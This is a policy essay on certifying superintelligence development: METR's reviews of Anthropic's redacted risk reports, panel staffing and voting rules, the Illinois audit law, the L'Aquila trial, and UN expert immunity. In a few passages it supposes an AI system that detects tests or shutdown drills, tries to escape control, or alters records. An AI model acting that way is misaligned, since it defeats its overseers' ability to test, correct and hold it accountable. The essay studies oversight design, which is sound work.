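Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

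Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a company close to building a superintelligence would have a stronger one. But scientists cannot form the broad consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for if only a handful of examiners have seen the evidence, and giving those examiners better access would not solve this. If the evidence has to stay secret, other scientists could agree only that the examiners were competent and their method was sound. A drafter should decide whether that counts as scientific consensus, because it may be the only kind available for a specific project.

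Secrecy can also hide a difference between what a company tells the public and what it believes. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

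Two descriptions of the same evidence may both be accurate, but small differences in wording matter when a threshold is involved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A certifier should have the right to correct a company's public account of evidence the certifier has seen in private, even when it cannot publish that evidence.

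A company can also leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions but relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. The evaluators did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence. A certifier would therefore need a right to the underlying data, not only to an unredacted report.

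In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was the staff survey, which had a small sample and questions too coarse to measure the overall risk well. METR's reviews have no legal force, so Anthropic could have ignored the criticism, but it let the evaluators back in that August for a longer review.

That is to the company's credit, but access by invitation is a weak basis for a certificate. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and says these companies have given it access and free use of their models. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment. Any of these companies could still refuse the next request, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would remove this problem. A certifier might not need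 that right if it could refuse a certificate to any company that denied it access.

### How many people it would take

The UN Panel wrote its first report after one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. If every online meeting lasted two hours and all 40 members attended everything, which is generous, each member would have spent about 144 hours in meetings, or about 5,760 hours for the whole Panel. Members also drafted and read outside the meetings, but they have other jobs.

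The UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because its job is to test advanced models. Britain put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year. A hundred full-time staff work 5,760 hours in about eight working days.

The Panel's support staff would not close the gap. The Panel lists 21 people in its secretariat, including the coordinator. Three handle communications, two handle fundraising and logistics, and none has the job of testing models. The members also have other subjects to cover. Their second thematic brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed on 20 November 2026, is about what countries need to benefit from AI, and they plan others on topics such as the environment and child safety. The members would have to fit certifying a superintelligence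 into their spare time alongside this work.

The assessment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the work involved in certification. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, and they were examining one question at one company. The following figures are only illustrative:

- If a safety case made 40 claims that each took as much work, examining it would take about 21 person-years, or 42 people for six months. At £200,000 a person per year, including overheads, that would cost about £4 million.
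- If each staged test cost £100 in computing power, the 3,000 clean trials needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would cost £300,000. The three million needed for a rate below 0.0001% would cost £300 million, more than four times the institute's annual budget.

A government could easily afford the staff, and several governments together could afford the computing power. Recruiting the staff would probably be harder. The UN Panel's preliminary report says most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and companies can pay far more than a public body. Many of the people qualified to examine a frontier system have worked for the company that built it or for one of its rivals.

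### National testers and an international judge

An international certifier could avoid hiring most of these people if national institutes did the testing and the certifier only judged the results. WHO's prequalification programme already works partly this way, since many of its assessors come from national regulators.

National institutes have staff, secure buildings and, in principle, the backing of national law. Companies may be more willing to show secrets to their own government than to a body whose members come from 37 countries. The international body would add a judgment independent of any one government, which an American institute could not offer to China, or a Chinese one to the United States. Some working relationships already exist, since METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

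However, the judge would see only what the testers sent. A government that wanted its own company to reach superintelligence first could pressure its institute to test gently, or could withhold a bad result. Few countries could check the work. According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

Institutes from two countries that do not trust each other could test the same system, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, where an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve large training runs. The international body could also keep a small laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests, as the IAEA took its own samples of the water at Fukushima. Both safeguards would need the consent of the company's home government, which for most leading companies is the US government.

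Britain's institute could test for the UN Panel more easily than for the Report, whose secretariat it helps to staff.

### The Illinois audit law

Some legislators have begun to require access by law instead of leaving it to developers' invitation. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only one of three similar state laws to require independent audits. The other two, in California and New York, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

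The Illinois law requires a large developer to write and publish a framework that covers the assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer must then hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" (statute quoted by DLA Piper, 2026). This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

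The law gives auditors a right of access, sets requirements for their competence and conflicts of interest, and provides for the publication of results, all of which a certifier would need. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes a duty to keep unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later see what a company had redacted. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work. It compares the audits to those the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

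But an auditor under this law checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for having and following a framework, not whether its model is safe. The company writes the framework itself, so a company with lax limits could pass. The developer also hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid a harsh report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a citizen who thought an audit was a sham could not sue under it.

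The choice of auditors was disputed from the start. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that one critic told a committee he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Amendments then clarified who may be an auditor and moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, which the audits will almost certainly cover, was among those who helped shape them by suggesting changes.

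Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. She has a point, and a panel deciding whether a superintelligence is controllable would have even less to go on than an auditor judging a company's safety framework.

The Illinois audits will be useful before anyone needs a superintelligence certificate. By 2030, three rounds of them should have produced a group of experienced auditors and some record of what companies tried to withhold.

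### Rules for reaching and ending a verdict

#### The written standard

A standard can describe a result, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe, or a procedure, such as a list of tests that the company must pass. People care about the result, but nobody can yet measure it for a superintelligence. A company can prove that it followed a procedure, but it might follow every step and still build something dangerous.

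The law should probably require an applicant both to pass every part of the procedure and to convince the examiners that the overall risk is low enough. The standard should be finished before the first application arrives, since any later change would look like a favour to the applicant or an attack on it. Ideally, one group would write the standard and another would apply it, so that the examiners could not loosen the test to fit a system they liked.

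#### The vote

A certifier would need a voting threshold, which neither body has. A high threshold makes the certifier less likely to approve an unsafe system but more likely to reject a safe one.

The table shows the trade-off for a panel of 40 if members vote independently and each has a 40% chance of voting for an unsafe system and a 70% chance of voting for a safe one. These percentages are invented, and real experts might do better or worse.

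| Yes votes needed | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of approving a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (a simple majority) | About 7% | About 99% |
| 27 (two-thirds) | About 0.04% | About 70% |
| 30 (three-quarters) | Below 0.001% | About 31% |
| 36 (nine-tenths) | Practically zero | About 0.3% |

On these assumptions, a two-thirds threshold looks attractive because it removes nearly all the danger and still approves most safe systems. But the members would not vote independently, because they would read the same safety case and rely on many of the same studies. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in this shared evidence misleads all of them into approving an unsafe system, the chance of approving one cannot fall below 5%, even if approval requires a unanimous vote. Beyond a certain point, adding a second team with different methods would improve safety more than raising the threshold.

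The other option is consensus without a vote, which fits the wording of the Statement on Superintelligence. In practice it would give every member a veto, including any who think nobody should ever build a superintelligence.

#### Recusal and funding

Max Tegmark's ban on judges from the companies is easy to defend in public but would deprive the certifier of expertise. The certifier could instead let such people serve and make them stand aside when a case involves their employer, its rivals or their own investments. Since almost every large AI company competes with the others, a rule that covered rivals would probably exclude everyone who works for one. People from the companies could still explain the evidence to the judges without voting.

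If eight of 40 members recuse themselves, a two-thirds majority of the rest takes only 22 votes, or 55% of the whole panel. The rules should therefore require a fixed number of yes votes, so that a recusal or absence has the same effect as a no.

Applicants, governments or donors could fund the certifier. The UN Panel's dispute over its donors shows the problem with donations, and governments may cut the budget after a verdict they dislike. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, which is fair because they benefit, but this makes the agency partly dependent on the industry it judges. Fees would be safer if the company paid in advance, owed the same amount whatever the verdict and had no say in who examined it. The Illinois law does not meet the last condition.

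#### Minority views

If 30 members vote yes and ten vote no, the public should know the vote count and why the ten disagreed. A published dissent shows readers how strong the consensus is and could warn engineers about a flaw that the majority discounted. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN Panel's "structural opacity", and a certifier that published only its conclusion would invite the same criticism.

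Naming the dissenters is harder to justify. It makes them answer for their reasons, but it also lets companies and governments put pressure on them, especially after a close vote. A certifier could publish the count and the reasons immediately and the names some years later. Members whose objections rest on secret evidence would need the right that METR kept, so that they could at least say that a redaction had removed the main part of their argument.

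#### Expiry

A certificate could last until someone withdraws it, or lapse unless the examiners renew it. An open-ended certificate is cheaper and gives the company some certainty about its investment. A certificate that lapses, as WHO's emergency recommendations do, suits a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

A certificate's term cannot be very short. If each examination takes eleven weeks, as the one at Anthropic did, a three-month certificate leaves about two weeks between examinations. A year would be more practical, if the certificate also lapsed whenever the company retrained the model, gave it new tools or let it run in a new setting. The Illinois law uses a similar trigger. According to Skadden, it requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model.

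Because the ban is on development, the first certificate would have to cover a plan instead of a finished system. The certifier could approve training in stages, each up to a stated level of capability, and examine the result before permitting the next stage. This would give the examiners real evidence sooner, but the company would have spent more money with each stage, making it harder for the certifier to refuse the next one.

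#### Withdrawal

The grounds for withdrawing a certificate are fairly easy to list: the company lied or hid evidence, refused access, or broke a condition of the certificate, or something happened that the safety case had ruled out. Withdrawing it in time is harder, because a panel that takes two months to write a brief could not stop a system that was trying to escape.

One official could have the power to suspend a certificate immediately, and the full panel could then vote within, say, 30 days on whether to restore it. False alarms would be expensive for the developer, and a rival might try to provoke them. But if the panel needed 27 votes to grant the certificate, it should need 27 to restore it, so that doubt would again count against the developer.

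A suspension must also stop the company from training or running the system. The certificate should therefore require the company to show at every stage, with an examiner watching, that it can halt training and shut the system down within a stated time. Like any other test, this would show little if the system detected that it was a drill.

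## The L'Aquila trial and what blame does to expert advice

Members of a certifying panel would vote knowing that people might blame them if the system turned out to be dangerous. The best-known case of experts being blamed for their advice is the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy.

### The meeting and the earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) counts about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas, a method most seismologists do not accept. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

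Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, then called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientists that advises the Italian government on disasters. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes his phone call to Daniela Stati, the regional councillor for civil protection. He told her that nobody should ever promise there would be no more earthquakes. But he also called the meeting a "media move" intended to "reassure and calm people", and told her in advance that the scientists would say 100 small tremors were better than silence because they released energy.

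On the evening of 31 March, six scientists met for an hour in L'Aquila with local officials and Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. The scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger. Franco Barberi, the commission's deputy president, added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Stati ended the meeting by thanking them for statements that would let her reassure the public.

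Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a local television station that there was no danger and that the scientific community kept confirming this. He said the tremors were a good sign because they discharged energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Local and national media ran this interview instead of the speakers' statements at the press conference after the meeting.

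At 3:32 in the morning of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two smaller shocks had struck a few hours earlier. Families in the area usually went outside after a strong tremor, and parents taught their children to do the same. Prosecutors argued that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of what the officials and scientists had told them.

### What the judges held the seven men responsible for

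On 22 October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted the six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and of causing injuries through negligence, and sentenced each to six years in prison. About 4,000 people had signed a petition to Italy's president after the indictment, and many scientists believed the court had punished the seven for failing to predict an earthquake. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the case one of the most misunderstood developments in disaster science.

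Prosecutors never accused the defendants of failing to predict the earthquake, according to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L’Aquila Earthquake Trial*, found no claim in Judge Billi's almost 1,000 pages of reasons that anyone could have predicted it. Billi accepted that earthquakes are unpredictable, and held this against the defendants because it meant nobody could predict that there wouldn't be one. He found that they had assessed the risk too superficially, without considering the poor state of the buildings or how many people lived in them, and had then falsely reassured the public.

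Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance had caused any deaths. Relatives and friends told him what each victim usually did after a tremor, whether the victim had heard about the meeting, and what the victim did afterwards. The indictment reproduced in the judgment of the Tribunale di L’Aquila (2012) lists 37 of the dead and five injured people. Billi excluded some of them, including an elderly woman who always slept near the door but could not have got out before her roof fell. This probably explains why Eos puts the number of deaths in the case at 29.

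On 10 November 2014 a court of appeal cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said the Italian state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest criminal court upheld the ruling on 20 November 2015. None of the seven had gone to prison, because Italy does not enforce such sentences before an appeal.

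The appeal judges gave four main reasons for clearing the scientists:

- The meeting was not an official session of the commission, because too few members attended and officials had called it through an emergency procedure.
- The scientists were advising the Civil Protection Department, and only the department had a duty to inform the public.
- No regulation specified what a proper risk assessment had to include.
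- The scientists' statements were correct by the standards of the science at the time.

Members of a certifying panel could probably use only the last of these defences, because they would meet officially, publish their verdict and work to a written standard. The standard would also protect them, but only if it was clear and they could show that they had followed it. Scotti points out that the Italian law in force in 2009 required the commission to help with "prediction" without making clear what that meant for unpredictable events. Parliament reworded the law in 2012, and she thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

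De Bernardinis lost his appeal because he had commented on seismology without being an expert, had not waited to hear the scientists, and had reassured people without good grounds. Part of the judges' reasoning was that he should have foreseen a strong earthquake because nobody could rule one out. Crispi objects that an event nobody can rule out is not necessarily foreseeable. If a court applied the judges' reasoning to superintelligence, anyone who approved a system would be at fault after a catastrophe, since no examiner could rule one out completely.

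According to the Italian news agency AGI (2016), a court in a separate case cleared Bertolaso, who had asked for the reassurance, and found nothing criminal in the phone call.

### Why a certifier might prefer to refuse

A panel can make two kinds of mistake about a superintelligence, but people would notice only one of them.

| | The system would have been safe | The system would have been dangerous |
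|---|---|---|
| The panel approves | People benefit, and most of the credit goes to the developer | A catastrophe happens, and the members' names are on the certificate |
| The panel refuses | People lose the benefits, but nobody can prove it | Nobody gets hurt, but nobody can prove that the panel was right |

After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for having held up its approval in the United States. If every country had refused the drug, nobody would have known that she was right. Under a worldwide ban, nobody would know whether the panel was right to turn down a system, because no country would be running it.

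Suppose a panel member cares only about her own career. With invented numbers, refusing to approve a system causes her 1 unit of trouble, mostly complaints from the company. If she approves a system that causes a catastrophe, the trial and the loss of her reputation cause her 10,000 units. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, approval causes her 10,000 × *p* units of trouble on average, so she will approve only if *p* is below 0.01%.

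In the earlier example, the public was better off going ahead whenever the risk was below 0.1%. This member would therefore refuse a system with a 0.05% risk, although approving it would be better for everyone else.

Supporters of the ban may not mind this caution, since they want doubt to count against the developer. But the public's limit of 0.1% already allows for how terrible a catastrophe would be. A member who is stricter than that because she fears blame protects herself and leaves the public worse off.

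She could also write something vague instead of a yes or a no. According to the indictment, the scientists at L'Aquila said that a strong earthquake was improbable in the short term, although they could not absolutely exclude it. Despite this caveat, Stati used their statements as reassurance, and the scientists were convicted at the first trial, where Billi called the information incomplete, inaccurate and contradictory.

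A panel that wrote "we found no evidence that this system would escape control" might think it had avoided giving a verdict, but the company would quote the sentence as an approval. A panel afraid of blame could also protect itself by reporting that experts disagree, as the International AI Safety Report does on loss of control. A law could require a yes or a no and treat any other answer as a no.

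### Pressure to approve

Fear of blame did not stop the officials at L'Aquila from reassuring people. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks to calm the public, and have faced few consequences when they were wrong. If they are right, the trial was unusual because it held officials accountable for false reassurance.

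Late on 31 March, Barberi and fellow scientist Mauro Dolce each phoned Bertolaso to say the meeting had gone as instructed. Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that the meeting was a political stunt. Billi thought so too, and wrote of the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation", according to Physics World. The appeal judges disagreed, noting that the invitation to the scientists had not mentioned public communication. Either way, the scientists spent an hour answering officials' questions, and nobody asked whether the city's buildings would survive a strong earthquake.

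The pressure on a panel judging superintelligence would be much stronger. The applicant might be one of the world's most valuable companies, and its government might fear that a rival country would build superintelligence first. If pressure from both raised the penalty for refusing in the example from 1 unit to 100, the panel member would approve any system with a risk below 1%, which is ten times the public's limit.

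Fear of blame and pressure to approve would therefore offset each other only by luck. Phone calls urging approval come before the vote, while a trial is a remote possibility years later, so the pressure may influence the panel more than the example suggests. A panel would probably be too strict with a small company that has no powerful friends and too lenient with a national champion.

Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, saw no merit in prosecuting public servants who had acted in good faith. According to *Scientists on Trial*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, he wanted to separate scientific advisers from the officials who weigh the benefits of protecting people against the harm from false alarms. This separation would help a certifier resist pressure, because its members could tell a minister that the benefits of superintelligence were not theirs to weigh. It would not reduce their fear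 of blame, since they would still have signed the finding.

### Evidence on defensive advice

In 2013, a few months after the convictions, officials evacuated part of the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, including hospitals and care homes, because of an earthquake risk. Nothing happened, and everyone went home the next day, according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* Franco Gabrielli, who then ran the Civil Protection Department, called such alarmism the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence. His spokesperson said that when scientists put a risk between zero and 40%, they now reported it as 40%.

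This is one episode, and the people who blamed the verdict worked for the department whose former deputy head had just been convicted. Broader evidence comes from *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a survey of 950 managers in a public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but chooses another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. Such decisions were widespread at every level of the hierarchy. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) attributes them to a poor attitude to mistakes and a lack of open communication.

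Doctors report even more of this behaviour. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 American physicians said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. The sample came from specialties in which patients often sue, so the share is probably lower among doctors in general. By one estimate, defensive medicine in the United States costs about $46 billion a year.

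Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither covered anyone who certifies dangerous technology. People may underreport their defensive behaviour, or exaggerate it when they want protection from lawsuits. The medical example suggests such behaviour is not always bad. An unnecessary biopsy can hurt a patient, but an extra test of a superintelligence might find a problem. However, the tests that best protect an examiner in court are the standard ones everybody else runs, and a superintelligence would be most likely to recognise those as tests.

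Defensive officials may also do nothing. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe officials who avoid useful decisions because they fear personal losses, and look for evidence of this in insurance data. A certifier could do the same by asking an applicant for more and more documents without ever voting. A deadline would prevent this if the application failed when the panel missed it.

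How judges define negligence affects how defensive experts become. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), the legal scholar Domenico Notaro compares the final L'Aquila ruling with one on the 1998 landslides at Sarno, in which the same court had expected officials to assume the most destructive outcome possible. He welcomes the judges' move away from that standard, but thinks they still made people responsible for dangers that science can neither confirm nor exclude. In his view, this pushes experts towards extreme caution without telling them what to do. Nearly all the dangers of superintelligence are also ones that science can neither confirm nor exclude.

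### When punishment would come too late

The Italian courts could hold people responsible because most of Italy was unharmed. After a catastrophe caused by a certified superintelligence, a trial might fail for several reasons:

- If the system had caused human extinction, there would be no judges or victims left. If people had lost control without dying out, the courts might not be able to enforce anything.
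- The L'Aquila case took more than six and a half years to reach a final ruling, and a system that was still causing harm would not wait that long.
- Billi could ask relatives what each victim had heard and done. A superintelligence might have altered the records, and the panel, the company and its staff would all blame one another.
- No prison sentence or compensation could match the harm, and the threat of punishment cannot influence the next panel if there is no next panel.

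A panel member who understood this would have less to fear from approving. Suppose she faces no pressure to approve, so that she again loses 1 unit by refusing, but she thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone could punish her after a catastrophe. Her average loss from a catastrophe falls from 10,000 units to 100, and she will approve systems with a risk of up to 1%. Blame might therefore make experts too cautious about moderate accidents and not cautious enough about the worst ones.

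A panel member could die in the catastrophe too, but that gives her no more reason to be careful than anyone else has, and people often risk their lives for money, fame or the hope of a cure. A member with a fatal illness might reasonably want to take a chance that a healthy 30-year-old would refuse.

Punishment after the event also depends heavily on luck. If a careless panel approved a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the panel would escape blame 99 times out of 100, and people would probably praise its courage.

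It would be better to check the panel's work before anything goes wrong. Airports already check security staff this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and records who spots them. Supervisors could likewise give a certifying panel safety cases with planted flaws, mixed with sound ones for less dangerous systems, and publish how often it approved the flawed cases and refused the sound ones. They could then replace members who did badly, which would give the panel a reason to avoid unjustified refusals that it otherwise lacks.

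The test would still have a large gap, because supervisors can plant only flaws that people have already thought of, and a safety case for a superintelligence might contain a flaw that nobody has thought of.

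## Legal immunity and liability of panel members and report writers

Members of the UN Panel have legal immunity for their official work, but the people who write the Report do not appear to have any, so certifying would probably expose them to more legal risk.

### The immunity of UN experts

The Panel's members are experts on mission, a status for people who work for the UN without being its employees. Their immunity comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a treaty that the General Assembly adopted in 1946 and most countries have joined. Section 22 gives these experts "immunity from legal process of every kind" for anything they say, write or do in the course of their mission. This covers criminal charges and claims for damages. If the scientists at L'Aquila had been UN experts on mission, Italy could not have tried them for their advice without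 the UN's consent.

The members keep their immunity after their terms end in February 2029. If they certified a system just before then and it caused a disaster in 2035, they would still be immune.

Section 22 also makes experts' papers inviolable, so courts and police may not seize them. A company handing over its training records would probably welcome this, because a competitor could not get them from a panel member through a lawsuit. The same protection would prevent accident victims from getting the records that way.

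The immunity exists for the UN's benefit, so an expert cannot waive it. The Secretary-General can waive it, and has a duty to do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), the Secretary-General alone also decides whether the immunity applies, and may consider the views of the body that appointed the expert. After a catastrophe, the Secretary-General would therefore decide whether anybody could prosecute the Panel's members, and might also have recommended them for the Panel.

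### Two opinions from the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has twice advised on how far Section 22 reaches.

The first case concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member of a UN human rights sub-commission, which asked him in 1985 to report on human rights and young people. Mazilu told the UN that his government refused to let him travel and was pressing him to give up the report. Romania replied that he was gravely ill. It also argued that people with occasional tasks like his were not experts on mission, and that an expert's immunity begins only when he sets out on a journey.

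In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989), the ICJ unanimously found that Section 22 applied to Dumitru Mazilu, a UN special rapporteur. According to the opinion, people who serve on UN committees in a personal capacity are experts on mission whether or not they travel. They can rely on their immunity even against their own government, unless it made a valid reservation to Section 22. Both points help members of the AI Panel, who mostly meet online and would probably be sued at home first. Anyone drafting a law that relies on the Panel should still check whether any of the members' 37 countries made such a reservation.

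Immunity from the courts did little for Mazilu, because Romania kept him in the country without going to court. Governments can still put pressure on UN experts without putting them on trial. In July 2025, for example, the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert who had criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza.

The second case more closely resembles what a company might do if the Panel refused it a certificate. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. After a magazine published an interview with him in 1995, two companies sued him for defamation, asking for about $12 million each. Other plaintiffs later filed two more lawsuits. The Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had been speaking as a UN expert, but a Malaysian judge treated this as a mere opinion and ordered him to pay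 costs. Malaysia's highest court refused to hear his appeal, calling him "an unpaid, part-time provider of information", a description that would also fit the members of the AI Panel.

The ICJ advised by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy, a UN special rapporteur, was immune. According to the ICJ's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), national courts must presume that the Secretary-General's finding is correct, and may set it aside only "for the most compelling reasons". They must also decide on immunity before hearing the rest of the case. The judges did not consider whether Cumaraswamy's comments were fair. A panel member whose remarks reduced a company's value by billions could expect the same protection, though Cumaraswamy had to wait more than two years for it.

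Immunity covers only what an expert says as part of the mission. If Yoshua Bengio criticised a company in both a Panel brief and the Report, he would be immune for the brief but not for the Report. If he criticised it in an interview, the Secretary-General would have to decide which role he was speaking in.

### The rules that UN experts must follow

The 2002 regulations also govern experts' conduct, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists them among its members' obligations. The regulations partly fill a gap in resolution 79/325, which has no procedure for handling members' conflicts of interest. An expert with a stake in a business that could benefit from their UN position must sell the stake or formally step aside from the matter. Financial statements that the Secretary-General requests under these rules remain confidential, so publishing members' full declarations,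 as the Umeå researchers want, might require a rule change.

Experts must avoid public statements that cast doubt on their impartiality, and the UN decides which statements do. A co-chair who campaigned for a ban while the Panel was examining an application might well break this rule. Experts also may not accept honours from governments for their official work, so a serving member who kept a dangerous system off the market could not accept a government medal like the one Frances Kelsey received.

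On paper, members may not reveal non-public information they learned in their role, even after they leave, unless doing so is part of their normal duties or the body that appointed them agrees. The General Assembly appoints the Panel, so a member who wanted to expose a flaw in a company's safety case might need the Assembly's permission.

The official commentary acknowledges that this duty may be hard to enforce against former experts, and suggests at least marking their files so that the UN does not engage them again. For serving experts, it mentions ending their assignment or admonishing them. A company would want stronger penalties before letting a panel member see the weights of its most valuable model.

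### What immunity left for Haiti's cholera victims

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, after the UN had sent peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was endemic. Victims alleged that the UN had not tested the troops, and that sewage from their base had contaminated a river that tens of thousands of people relied on for water. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, put the toll at about 10,000 dead and nearly a million sick.

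The ICJ noted in Cumaraswamy's case that the UN may have to pay for damage its agents cause in their official work, but that national courts may not hear the claims. Section 29 of the 1946 Convention instead requires the UN to offer "appropriate modes of settlement". When the Haitian victims asked for compensation, the UN answered that their claims were "Not Receivable", according to an appeal brief published by the Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti (IJDH, 2014). The UN explained that considering the claims would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

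The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN has no immunity if it offers no settlement. The UN did not appear in court, but the American government argued in its support. In the Second Circuit's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), three federal appeal judges ruled against the victims for these reasons:

- The Convention names only one exception to the UN's immunity, an express waiver, which implies that there are no others.
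- Individuals cannot go to court over a breach of the treaty unless a government has objected to the breach, and none had.
- The American plaintiffs' constitutional right of access to the courts did not override the UN's immunity, since American law has long accepted immunities for judges, prosecutors and legislators.

The LaVenture plaintiffs argued instead that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly stating that it would accept liability for harm by peacekeepers. The courts rejected that too. In December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million programme to fight cholera and help the victims. The programme depended on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

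The Georges case concerned the UN and two senior officials rather than experts on mission, but people harmed by a system that the Panel had certified would face similar obstacles. The members and the UN would both be immune, and the UN could again dismiss the claims as policy matters. The UN might also deny responsibility for the mistake, because the Panel's preliminary report states that the Panel is responsible for the content and that the report does not represent the UN's views. The victims could sue the developer, if it still existed and could pay damages. Otherwise they would have to persuade a government to take up their case with the UN, which could lead to another ICJ opinion.

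### Who could sue the Report's writers

The front matter of the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions no immunity or indemnity for its writers. Their contracts may promise one but do not appear to be public. Most of the writers are affiliated with a university or research institute that might cover their legal costs, but an independent writer such as Stephen Clare might have no such backing.

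English law is the natural starting point, because the British government owns the Report's text and one of its departments handles enquiries about it. Under the House of Lords' 1963 decision in Hedley Byrne v Heller, people who give careless advice can owe damages to someone who reasonably relied on it, if they had taken on responsibility towards that person. Caparo v Dickman (1990) kept this duty narrow. A company had bought shares in another firm after reading its audited accounts, and the judges held that auditors do not owe a duty to everyone who might read the accounts and invest. The Report addresses readers all over the world, so an investor who lost money by relying on it would almost certainly lose a claim for damages.

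Someone who suffers a physical injury has a better chance of holding a certifier liable. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The aircraft could not legally fly without that certificate, just as nobody could legally build a superintelligence without one. If the Report began to certify named systems, its writers would resemble the inspector in Perrett more than the auditors in Caparo.

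A disclaimer would not solve the liability problem. In Hedley Byrne the bank escaped liability because it had given its advice "without responsibility", but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses and government departments from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The Report's current disclaimer concerns whose views the text represents and does not mention liability.

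| Who might sue | Whom they might sue | Legal basis | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor who relied on the Report | The government or the writers | Negligent advice | Very low |
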